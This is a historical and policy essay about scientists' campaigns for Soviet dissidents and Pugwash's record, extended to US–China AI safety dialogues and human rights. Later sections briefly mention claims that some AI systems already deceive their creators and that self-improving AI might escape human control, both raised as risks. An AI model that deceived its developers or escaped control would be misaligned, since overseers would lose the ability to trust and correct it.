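Shcharansky was the first to go free. On 11 February 1986 he crossed the Glienicke Bridge into West Berlin in an exchange that included spies from both sides. He had served almost nine years of a thirteen-year sentence.

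Orlov had finished his seven years in a labour camp and was living in exile in Kobyay, a settlement in Yakutia. His release followed another spy case. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist working for the United Nations in New York, and a week later, on 30 August, the KGB detained the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff in Moscow. Under the agreement that followed, both men went home and the Soviet government let Orlov and his wife leave for the United States. By then he had served more than nine and a half years of a twelve-year sentence.

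These bargains explain when the prisoners were released. Neither the American scientists' boycott nor private appeals at Pugwash meetings could have provided a captured spy to exchange. But officials in Washington had to choose which of the Soviet Union's hundreds of political prisoners to ask for, and the scientists' campaigns had done more than anything else to keep Orlov's case known.

By late 1985 those campaigns were very large. The International Campaign – Orlov and Shcharansky's *Bulletin of October-November 1985* (1985) printed an appeal from 85 Nobel laureates to the members of the Soviet Academy. It also listed support from national academies, physical and mathematical societies in more than a dozen countries, and six foreign members of the Soviet Academy. The French mathematician Henri Cartan and his Canadian colleague Israel Halperin ran the campaign.

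In September they had written to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become the Soviet leader that March. They said they understood the Soviet fear that a "fascist madman" might one day control the forces facing the Soviet Union, and that he should understand their own fear that the KGB might come to control Soviet forces. They argued that he could win foreigners' trust only by treating people humanely, and Gorbachev, who wanted arms agreements, needed that trust more than his predecessors had.

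Some Pugwash people are among the individuals listed, though Pugwash is not among the organisations. One is Victor Weisskopf, who had attended the first Pugwash meeting. Another, the Brazilian mathematician Ubiratan D'Ambrosio, also served as one of the campaign's local contacts. By 1989 he was on the Pugwash Council alongside Vitaly Goldansky and Anatoly Gromyko. Public support for Orlov evidently did not bar someone from serving with senior Soviet members, at least after the political climate had changed.

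Sakharov's case took longer because no exchange could settle it. The KGB insisted he knew too many secrets to leave the country. In July 1985, during another hunger strike, he wrote to Gorbachev and offered to limit his public activities if Bonner could go abroad for treatment. Gorbachev asked the KGB and the foreign ministry to reconsider. On 28 August they recommended letting her go but still refused to let him leave. She had heart surgery in Boston in January 1986 and returned in June.

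That February Sakharov had written to Gorbachev again, this time on behalf of twelve prisoners, including Orlov. The KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, replied in June that the courts had fully proved the guilt of all twelve. He said that 172 people were then in camps or exile for anti-Soviet agitation and 179 for slandering the Soviet system. Less than four months later Orlov was in America. The KGB had not changed its opinion of him, but Gorbachev now stood to gain from releasing him.

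The Politburo discussed Sakharov's return on 10 November 1986, according to Rubenstein and Gribanov. Gorbachev read out a document, apparently a letter from Sakharov, and said that its author seemed to be thinking in the interests of the country. "This factor interested me most of all," he said. He wanted the Academy's new president, Guri Marchuk, to visit Sakharov and ask him to use his knowledge for the nation. Gorbachev answered "Let him speak" when Chebrikov warned that Sakharov had not promised complete silence.

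On 9 December Chebrikov, Marchuk and Yegor Ligachev, a conservative party secretary, submitted the formal proposal for Sakharov's return. They doubted that he would keep out of human rights work, but concluded that his return would carry "fewer political costs than his continued isolation in Gorky". Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov a week later.

Anatoly Marchenko, one of the twelve prisoners on whose behalf Sakharov had written, died in prison that December after a long hunger strike. The same form of protest had got Alexeyeva her visa in seventeen days. Marchenko was a worker and a writer, well known to people who followed Soviet dissent but to few others. If the date of the Politburo meeting is right, his death cannot have caused the decision about Sakharov, though it may have caused the decision to be carried out sooner.

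### Did the scientists' protests matter?

Rhéaume (1999), in *Science et droits de l'homme*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University, makes the strongest claim for the scientists' influence. He argues that Western scientists' protests reached an unprecedented level after the exile and played "a crucial role" in Sakharov's release. He reasons that the Soviet military and its industries depended on Western science for some of their prestige, so Western scientists' opinions carried weight in Moscow. The exile made boycotts acceptable even to large scientific societies that had shortly before been reluctant to protest in public.

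Rhéaume drew on the papers of the Berkeley campaign SOS and on interviews with dozens of scientists in America, France and Britain. Such sources are very good evidence of how much people protested and what they sacrificed, but weaker evidence of why Gorbachev acted, since campaigners naturally remember their own part in a success. Andrew Sessler, whom Mervis calls a co-founder of SOS in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*, was more modest at the time, saying that "the Soviets are moving to solve some of these problems themselves".

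The party documents give Rhéaume some support. Andropov and Rudenko wrote in December 1979 that Sakharov's conduct amounted to treason, which carried a maximum penalty of death. But they advised against a trial, because it would take two or three months and the West would campaign loudly throughout. Fear of foreign publicity helped to keep him out of a labour camp. For a similar reason, the KGB decided in March 1982 not to prosecute Bonner, though it went ahead two years later.

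The KGB also measured its success by how little foreigners talked about Sakharov. In June 1981 Andropov reported with satisfaction that newspaper articles were dwindling and that correspondents now rarely visited Bonner's flat. He had also warned the Central Committee that American physicists and the NAS were planning a conference for Sakharov's sixtieth birthday. This supports Sakharov's belief that publicity protected him, and the fear among Moscow dissidents that the KGB would exploit any sign that the West was forgetting him.

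There is much less evidence that the boycotts helped. A KGB report written some time after November 1980 cites Sakharov's appeals to curtail scientific contacts as proof that he wanted to worsen international relations, so the KGB disliked the idea. But neither the Politburo discussion of November 1986 nor the December proposal mentions a boycott, the NAS or the loss of exchanges. In August 1985 the KGB and the foreign ministry predicted that scientists would join a campaign to let Sakharov emigrate, but still advised refusing him.

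Soviet leaders would in any case have struggled to tell how much contact they had lost because of the boycotts. Frank Press, Handler's successor at the NAS, told Congress in August 1983 that scientific contacts were "withering" for several reasons. The American government was worried about losing technology and wanted to punish Moscow over Afghanistan and Poland. Soviet bureaucracy and secrecy also hindered contact, and American scientists were disgusted by the treatment of their colleagues. Ending Sakharov's exile would have removed only one of these obstacles.

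The timing also counts against the view that the boycotts were decisive. They were at their height under Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, and Sakharov's treatment got worse. The important change was Gorbachev's arrival as leader in 1985. But Gorbachev gained from releasing Sakharov only because the exile had become notorious. In January 1987 four senior officials reported that the foreign response had been favourable and had shown how serious the changes in the Soviet Union were. They dismissed talk of "pressure from the West" as tendentious. Yet nobody abroad would have taken the release of an unknown physicist as a sign of reform, and the protesters had made Sakharov's exile a test of it.

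So publicity probably mattered a good deal, and boycotts helped mainly by creating it. A scientist who cancelled a trip got into the newspapers and reminded Soviet officials of Sakharov, even if they did not care about losing the lecture. Bonner seems to have held a similar view. According to KGB eavesdroppers, she attributed her permission to travel to her husband's "self-sacrifice", pressure from foreign politicians and public figures, and her family's protests.

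Soviet scientists hardly figured in the decision. At the Politburo meeting, Gorbachev recalled that they had supported Sakharov's removal from Moscow and said somebody ought to tell them about the new approach. Gromyko, the former foreign minister, said, "I think the scientists will act properly."

### Pugwash in the KGB's papers

The only document in the collection with Pugwash in its title changes the account of the Warsaw conference, because it shows that Sakharov's second letter to Pugwash, written in May 1982, did reach Warsaw. In it, the KGB chairman, Vitaly Fedorchuk, reported on 31 August 1982 that Americans had passed the letter to some of the delegates on 28 August, and that a Canadian scientist named Sommers intended to read it aloud and have the conference discuss it.

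Flora Lewis confirmed part of this in the column that annoyed Kaplan. She wrote that after "a charge of censorship" delegates received the letter privately, with no chance to debate it. Pugwash officials replied that the letter had circulated, along with other material critical of the Soviet and Polish governments. In all three accounts, participants could read the letter. The Council had secured the right to discuss any topic it chose in Warsaw, but if Lewis was correct, it did not use that right to debate a letter addressed to Pugwash.

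Fedorchuk thought the Americans wanted to use Sakharov's letter to offset the declaration by 97 Nobel laureates, which he praised for expressing the principles of the scientists' peace movement. His comments show that the Soviet authorities valued the conference for a text that did not embarrass them, and that they saw the letter as a threat to that text. However, the KGB tended to see American plots everywhere, and Fedorchuk's approval does not make the declaration wrong.

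Some people credit Pugwash with private help, but no letter, diary or witness account has emerged of anyone from Pugwash privately asking a Soviet official to free Sakharov, Orlov or Shcharansky. Kaplan could have hinted at such a request in his annual report for 1986–87, when all three were free. He listed twelve contributions that Pugwash had made or was making, and none concerned a prisoner. He may have kept quiet to protect a confidence, and a request might not appear in the selected papers that Russia has released.

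### What access had produced

The Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987) printed Kaplan's list in an assessment by Stone, who attended that year's conference in Austria. Most of the twelve items were about ideas. For example, Pugwash had recognised early that Star Wars would damage arms control, and had encouraged talks to calm nuclear suspicions between Argentina and Brazil. Other items were hopes for treaties that governments had not yet concluded.

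The most solid achievement was a visit that Pugwash itself had made to a large East German chemical plant that was closed to most Westerners. Its chemical weapons group had at last seen a factory in a socialist country, and Kaplan believed the visit had helped open the way for official exchanges of visits between East and West. The visit also answered a small part of Sakharov's objection about closed societies.

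Kaplan made a larger claim about armies. Since 1984 a Pugwash study group had been working out how NATO and the Warsaw Pact could rearrange their conventional forces to be able to defend but not easily attack. By 1987 the Warsaw Pact had adopted the idea, and one Pugwash insider told Stone that Gorbachev had picked it up. This is plausible because people from both alliances had discussed it repeatedly at Pugwash. But other groups promoted similar ideas, and nobody produced a document tracing the change in Soviet policy to the meetings.

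Kaplan also wrote that both superpowers had occasionally used Pugwash's good offices in the Geneva negotiations on nuclear and chemical weapons. Goodwin's *Pugwash* (1989) reports that Pugwash workshops in Geneva had given Soviet and American specialists an informal place to discuss problems in the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The workshops cannot be credited with the treaty, but they were useful because negotiators can float ideas in such a setting without committing their governments.

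Stone doubted that anyone could prove much more. He observed that even presidents find it hard to show that an achievement was theirs. He thought Pugwash's clearest success was spreading new ideas, which for its first 25 years mainly meant giving Soviet participants the latest Western thinking to take home. A treaty's central idea could usually be found in a Pugwash report from years before, which shows that Pugwash discussed the right ideas but not that governments got them from Pugwash.

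He wrote bluntly that because Pugwash statements needed the consent of the Soviet representatives, they could never openly contradict Soviet positions. This fits the Council's record at Banff.

Markov, who was 80, resigned as head of the Soviet group in 1987, citing his health and his disappointment with the results of his work. Many Western participants had thought that the Soviet side treated the post as a sinecure. Goldansky, a member of Velikhov's committee, succeeded him, and a senior American remarked that Pugwash had an opportunity "after some dormancy because the new Soviet group is alive". Pugwash had spent years protecting its relations with the old group, which its own members now described as inactive.

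FAS had defended Sakharov loudly since the 1970s and now boasted that its influence in Moscow had "never been higher". It pointed out that Soviet negotiators had proposed limits on testing space weapons very like those Pike had devised. FAS was praising itself, and its influence owed much to Velikhov's rise under Gorbachev. Even so, its record is hard to reconcile with the view that Soviet officials would listen only to people who kept quiet about prisoners.

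### Sakharov as a participant

Soon after returning to Moscow, Sakharov showed what he could add to an arms control meeting, at an international forum on nuclear weapons that Gorbachev's government organised in February 1987. The Soviet government then held that deep cuts in missiles had to wait for an agreement restraining Star Wars. Sakharov thought the Soviet Union should go ahead with the cuts and reserve the right to withdraw if the Americans deployed a defence in space.

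Stone had been urging a similar course since 1985, so Sakharov cannot have all the credit. By September 1987 a senior Soviet official was describing this course to American television as his government's strategy, and people in Moscow were calling it the Sakharov "finesse". Inside the Soviet Union, Sakharov had publicly disagreed with his government's policy, which no official Soviet delegate to Pugwash had been free to do, and within months the policy had moved toward his position.

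The KGB was still listening to Sakharov in June 1987, when it recorded him telling Stone and von Hippel why he would not campaign for permission to visit America. He said that only a huge foreign effort could overcome the secrecy rule, and that there were "many other important tasks" on which to press the Soviet authorities. He still believed in foreign pressure, but he thought it was limited and did not want it used on his own behalf.

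By July 1989 Sakharov could travel, and he attended the Pugwash conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He was by then an elected member of the Soviet parliament, as were Goldansky and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev, who also attended. The Soviet group had once told Stone that none of its members would come if Sakharov did. After the conference, Pugwash's Council wrote that the most important single factor in building global security through cooperation was the transformation of the Soviet Union under Gorbachev's policies of perestroika (reform) and glasnost (openness).

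## AI dialogues with China and the question of human rights

Pugwash still meets, and it has taken up artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026 it published news of a workshop in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons, and of an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. But newer groups run the best-known unofficial talks on AI between Western and Chinese experts. Like Pugwash, they bring rivals together to discuss a shared danger, and they face a version of the question Sakharov put to Pugwash. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang, and of other Turkic Muslims. The organisation considers this repression a crime against humanity.

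### What the dialogues have published

Among the AI dialogues with China, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) draw the most eminent scientists. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting with two colleagues near Oxford in October 2023. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the last in July 2025, and the organisers planned a fifth for early 2026.

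Each meeting produced a statement that participants signed by name. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" against developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on checking safety claims. The Shanghai statement dealt with evidence that some AI systems already deceive their creators.

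IDAIS has good access. After their discussions in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives and presented their statements. According to the organisers, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm".

IDAIS summarises all four meetings on its website without mentioning surveillance or detained scholars. The words "human rights" appear there only in one of Mary Robinson's former titles, United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights. She signed the Venice statement, so at least one participant knew the subject very well. She or others may have raised it in a closed session or with an official, as people sometimes did at Pugwash, and a public summary would probably not mention it.

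The longest-running talks on AI and national security are between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence who led the American side, said at an event that the talks began in October 2019 (transcript, Brookings 2025). According to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the two teams met quietly in neutral countries, and two private foundations paid for the talks. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the talks with helping to prepare the first official American–Chinese meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

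Two of the American participants, David Edelman and Ryan Hass, looked back on seven years of these talks in a podcast, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the dialogue rested on "mutual interest" and not on trust. He thought its advantage was that experts could explore ideas while governments kept "total deniability". Neither man mentioned human rights, surveillance or detained scholars. Two of their Chinese counterparts, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, did not mention them either in the essays that open a Tsinghua collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

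Another series, on the digital economy, held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials and experts talked off the record and then published an agreed text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Pugwash similarly combined private talks with agreed public statements, so Stone's criticism of it applies to these dialogues too: participants from a one-party state are unlikely to approve a text that contradicts the state on a matter it considers important.

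### Arguments for a narrow agenda

Few writers seem to have argued directly about whether AI safety talks should take up human rights, and fewer seem to have cited Pugwash's experience with Soviet prisoners. But there are several arguments for keeping the agenda short.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the new official talks to be a modest exchange of technical practice on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make weapons and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models, to prevent any large dispute from dominating the talks. A dispute over Xinjiang could clearly do that, but so could one over computer chips.

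Hass drew a similar lesson from the Geneva meeting of 2024, which he called "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. This is a good argument against surprising the other side, but a weaker one against raising a subject after fair warning, as FAS did on its 1983 visit to Moscow.

On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian argued in the Tsinghua collection that some AI risks are too large for any country to manage alone. She warned Washington against viewing every part of AI governance in terms of "technological containment or ideological competition". That September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she argued that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. Sun Chenghao hoped that a focus on risk would turn the two countries from competitors into "co-risk bearers". These essays are good evidence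 of what a leading Chinese institution is willing to discuss, but weaker evidence of what its staff think about Xinjiang, since they could not safely publish a demand that foreigners raise it.

Sun's agenda is wider than Xiao's. He proposed that the two countries also discuss the ethical and legal problems of AI, including how to preserve human agency and who should be responsible for harm. A Western participant could raise surveillance under that heading and still be on a topic the Chinese side had suggested.

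### Arguments for raising rights

Those who most want foreigners to speak up about rights in China have mainly addressed governments and the United Nations. Human Rights Watch called for a stronger international response to the repression in Xinjiang. In *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* (2025), a book extract published by ChinaFile, its former director Kenneth Roth argues that the Chinese government still cares about its reputation and "remains vulnerable to international censure", despite its economic power and readiness to retaliate. He thinks critics are safer when they speak out together.

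Some campaigners connect human rights with AI. In October 2026 a panel at American University in Washington discussed whether international law and democratic institutions could protect fundamental rights as China's political and technological influence grew, according to the Uyghur Transitional Justice Database's *China’s Growing Global Influence* (2026). But a scientist deciding what to say at a meeting in Shanghai would find little advice here on how much discussion of human rights a private dialogue could survive.

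Participants compare their work with Cold War talks. Edelman pointed out that American and Soviet representatives met when their security required it. The Beijing statement says that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Pugwash used to make much the same claim about itself, but nobody has been able to show how much it contributed. The comparison is also incomplete without the Soviet prisoners, because scientists at the time disagreed bitterly about their obligations to them.

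### Refusals and boycotts today

In 1978 the Committee of Concerned Scientists sent the Nobel laureates' cable about Shcharansky and urged geneticists to stay away from their congress in Moscow. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it took what looks like the opposite position, as journal editors debated whether to keep publishing papers by Russian and Belarusian scientists. Lebowitz, Plotz and colleagues (2022), in *CCS speaks against academic boycott of Russia and Belarus*, called it "unwarranted" to punish scientists for their governments' actions and insisted that science "must transcend national borders".

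The two positions are more compatible than they seem. In 1978 the committee asked Western scientists to give up their own trips because of particular prisoners, whereas a ban in 2022 would have had editors turn away authors because of their nationality. The ban would also have affected some of the Russians the committee most admired. The committee had published an open letter against the war signed by thousands of Russian scientists and science journalists whom their government was now punishing. Still, the 2022 letter condemned any limit on the exchange of scientific information between countries imposed because of their governments' actions, and the appeal over the genetics congress is hard to reconcile with that rule.

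A ban on Chinese authors would have the same fault, since it would also shut out Uyghur scholars and critics of the government. Some campaigners target specific research instead. The Belgian bioinformatician Yves Moreau has pressed journals for years to withdraw studies that used DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans, because people living under heavy police control may not have been free to refuse a sample. In February 2024 the journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers from China after he raised concerns about consent. A scientist can support this campaign and still attend a dialogue in Beijing.

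Governments have also restricted cooperation. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department limited exports to several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, over their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs. Scientific societies have to work out how such restrictions apply to them. Earlier that year, after the department had restricted trade with the telecommunications company Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE lifted the ban within days, once the department had clarified the rules. IEEE had imposed the ban to comply with the law, not to help a prisoner. Such a ban has little of the moral force of a scientist's own boycott, and scientists cannot offer to end it in return for someone's release.

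Other scientific bodies have gone to China. The International Science Council, which brings together national academies and scientific unions, held a meeting of its members in Beijing in October 2026. The participants issued a declaration that called, among other things, for responsible AI. Sun (2026), in *《北京科学宣言》发布*, a report for the state-run China News Service, lists its five proposals on AI:

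- common rules for using AI in research, adapted to each discipline
- AI in science that serves human welfare and does not widen global divisions
- shared ethical principles to keep AI safe, fair, accountable and free of discrimination
- governance based on evidence, with social scientists involved from the start
- more international cooperation through training and exchanges

The declaration also promised to support freedom and responsibility in science. The news report mentions neither human rights nor detained scholars, but this is weak evidence that the declaration omitted them, because a Chinese state agency would have had good reason to leave out an awkward passage. A promise of freedom and non-discrimination could still be useful later, as the Helsinki promises were to Orlov.

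### Whose colleagues are in prison

The Soviet cases moved Western scientists partly because the victims were physicists, mathematicians and biologists like themselves. China has persecuted scholars too. The economist Ilham Tohti, imprisoned since 2014, is serving a life sentence for separatism. The European Parliament awarded him its Sakharov Prize in 2019. The anthropologist Rahile Dawut, who recorded Uyghur folklore, disappeared in 2017, and the Dui Hua Foundation, an American group that tracks Chinese prisoners, reported in 2023 that she had also received a life sentence. Neither is a computer scientist, so participants in an AI dialogue are less likely to have worked with them or to feel that their own profession is under attack.

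The larger difference is that most victims in Xinjiang are not scholars. The boycotters of 1980 wanted the Soviet government to let one man, Sakharov, go home, and it could do so without changing its system. A foreign scientist could likewise ask for Tohti's release. But no one at a dialogue could expect to end the repression of a whole people by asking, and a campaign for a few professors might suggest that the other prisoners mattered less. Sakharov took some care to avoid this impression, appealing for Marchenko, a worker, as well as for scientists such as Orlov.

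### Surveillance as part of the subject

A dialogue on AI cannot separate its subject from repression as easily as Pugwash could separate hydrogen bombs from the KGB's treatment of Orlov. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, a prize-winning student essay by Lopez and Ottinger (2026), examines a Chinese law that took effect in the summer of 2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of the classroom and forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. This is a forecast, though it builds on a surveillance system that already uses AI.

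The *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), published by Human Rights in China, describes how the American company Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had misused Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman signed the IDAIS statements in Venice and Shanghai, so at least one participant's employer has faced this kind of misuse. The report also covers plans for an AI-powered "City Brain" in Hong Kong, which it treats as part of a wider concern about the monitoring of politically sensitive people.

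The organisers could fairly reply that they work on catastrophic risks, and that a dialogue that takes on every harm from AI will settle none of them. Their red lines deal with systems that escape human control or help people kill on a large scale, whereas facial recognition used by police stays firmly under human control. This justifies leaving surveillance out of a particular statement, but it would be odd to say that surveillance has nothing to do with AI. A statement could also set limits on mass surveillance by any government, which would cover Western police forces too. Chinese participants might find that easier to discuss than an accusation about Xinjiang.

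Sakharov's argument about secrecy gives safety researchers a further reason to care about human rights. The Venice statement, as published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes that developers show their own country's authorities that their systems do not cross the red lines. Other countries must then decide whether to believe those authorities. False assurances are riskier where engineers are free to talk to journalists. The signers recognised the problem, since IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for independent audits and research on verification. If researchers find technical ways to check what a developer has trained, an agreement will depend less on open societies, just as satellites made it possible to count missile launchers in a closed society. The same statement suggests making market access conditional on meeting safety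 standards, so its signers had no objection in principle to attaching conditions to cooperation.

### The risk to Chinese participants

A Soviet delegate who defended Sakharov would have risked his career and his ability to travel. A Chinese participant who criticised the government over Xinjiang could expect at least as much trouble, and might face it even without speaking out, because IDAIS publishes the names of everyone who signs its statements. Signatories have included heads of companies and laboratories, a doctoral student, and employees of a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry. If a draft mentioned Uyghurs, each Chinese participant would have to sign it or conspicuously decline.

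Western participants could avoid this by speaking only for themselves. At the Hamburg Forum in 1980, delegates from twelve Western countries cabled Brezhnev about Sakharov without asking their Soviet colleagues to join them. A Western scientist could also raise a case alone with an official, without exposing other participants. Either course might still cause trouble at home for the Chinese hosts who had invited the critic, and the hosts can judge that risk better than foreigners can.

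Foreigners also run some risk. Lopez and Ottinger note that the ethnic unity law applies, at least on paper, to anyone who undermines ethnic unity, in China or abroad, whatever their citizenship. Two of the four IDAIS meetings took place in China. A Western scientist who has relatives there, or who needs to return for work, has more reason to keep quiet than most of the Americans who signed pledges for Orlov in Berkeley had.

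It is harder to tell how far Sakharov's complaint about dependent delegates applies. Some Chinese participants work for state bodies, but Yao and others are leading scientists who can judge evidence of deception in an AI system whatever their government thinks. They may speak quite freely on technical questions, but a Western participant should probably assume that they cannot do so about their government's own use of AI.

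### What foreign scientists could withhold

Paul Flory believed that boycotts hurt the Soviet Union because its science depended on Western ideas. Few people would say that Chinese AI depends on them in the same way. Xiao calls China and the United States the world's two leading AI powers, and a Western researcher who stayed away from Shanghai would lose contact with some of the best laboratories in the field. The Chinese government might well regret losing prestigious visitors, but it could replace much of their knowledge.

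Publicity may be a better tool. It did more than the loss of exchanges to make Sakharov's exile damaging for Moscow, and Roth's view of Beijing suggests that it could work there too. But Sakharov was already one of the most famous men in the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev released him only after deciding that he wanted a reputation for reform. A campaign for a little-known Uyghur scholar would have neither advantage. Soviet leaders also withstood years of protest before 1986, so the length of a Chinese case could not be predicted even from a good comparison.

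Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* describes a 2025 conference in Shanghai that Premier Li Qiang opened. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned there that AI systems able to improve themselves might escape human control. Chinese scientists with such access to the leadership could in theory pass on a private question about a prisoner. But Velikhov told Stone in 1983 that the Soviet Academy had no power over such cases, and a Chinese scientist might truthfully give the same answer.

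### Official channels

FAS exempted Pugwash from its boycott partly because the cold war was getting worse, whereas official talks on AI between the United States and China are expanding in late 2026. In September the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November.

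The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing AI systems (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

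Now that these channels are open, the two sides can also discuss a dangerous AI system outside the unofficial dialogues, and losing one of those dialogues over a remark about Tohti would do less harm than it would have done a year earlier. But official talks on AI lapsed for more than two years after the Geneva meeting of 2024, while the unofficial ones continued, so the organisers can reasonably expect to be needed again.

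Human rights have their own official channel, though a poor one. Members of the United Nations regularly review one another's human rights records, and China's turn came in January 2024. ChinaFile's *Beijing Is Pouring Resources into Its UN Human Rights Review* (2024) argues that the Chinese government worked hard to prevent any real scrutiny. A Western scientist who raised Xinjiang at an AI dialogue also could not appeal to an agreement like the Helsinki Final Act, because China and the United States have no equivalent.

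Official AI talks are unlikely to fill the gap. Edelman noted that when diplomats call a process "intergovernmental", they generally mean that companies and civil society are not invited, and civil society includes human rights groups. Organisers of unofficial dialogues can invite anyone their hosts will accept. They could ask a surveillance specialist or a Uyghur scholar living abroad to speak. The Soviet Pugwash group threatened to stay away if Sakharov attended, and Chinese participants might do the same over such a speaker, but an organiser could ask them privately whether they would object before sending the invitation.
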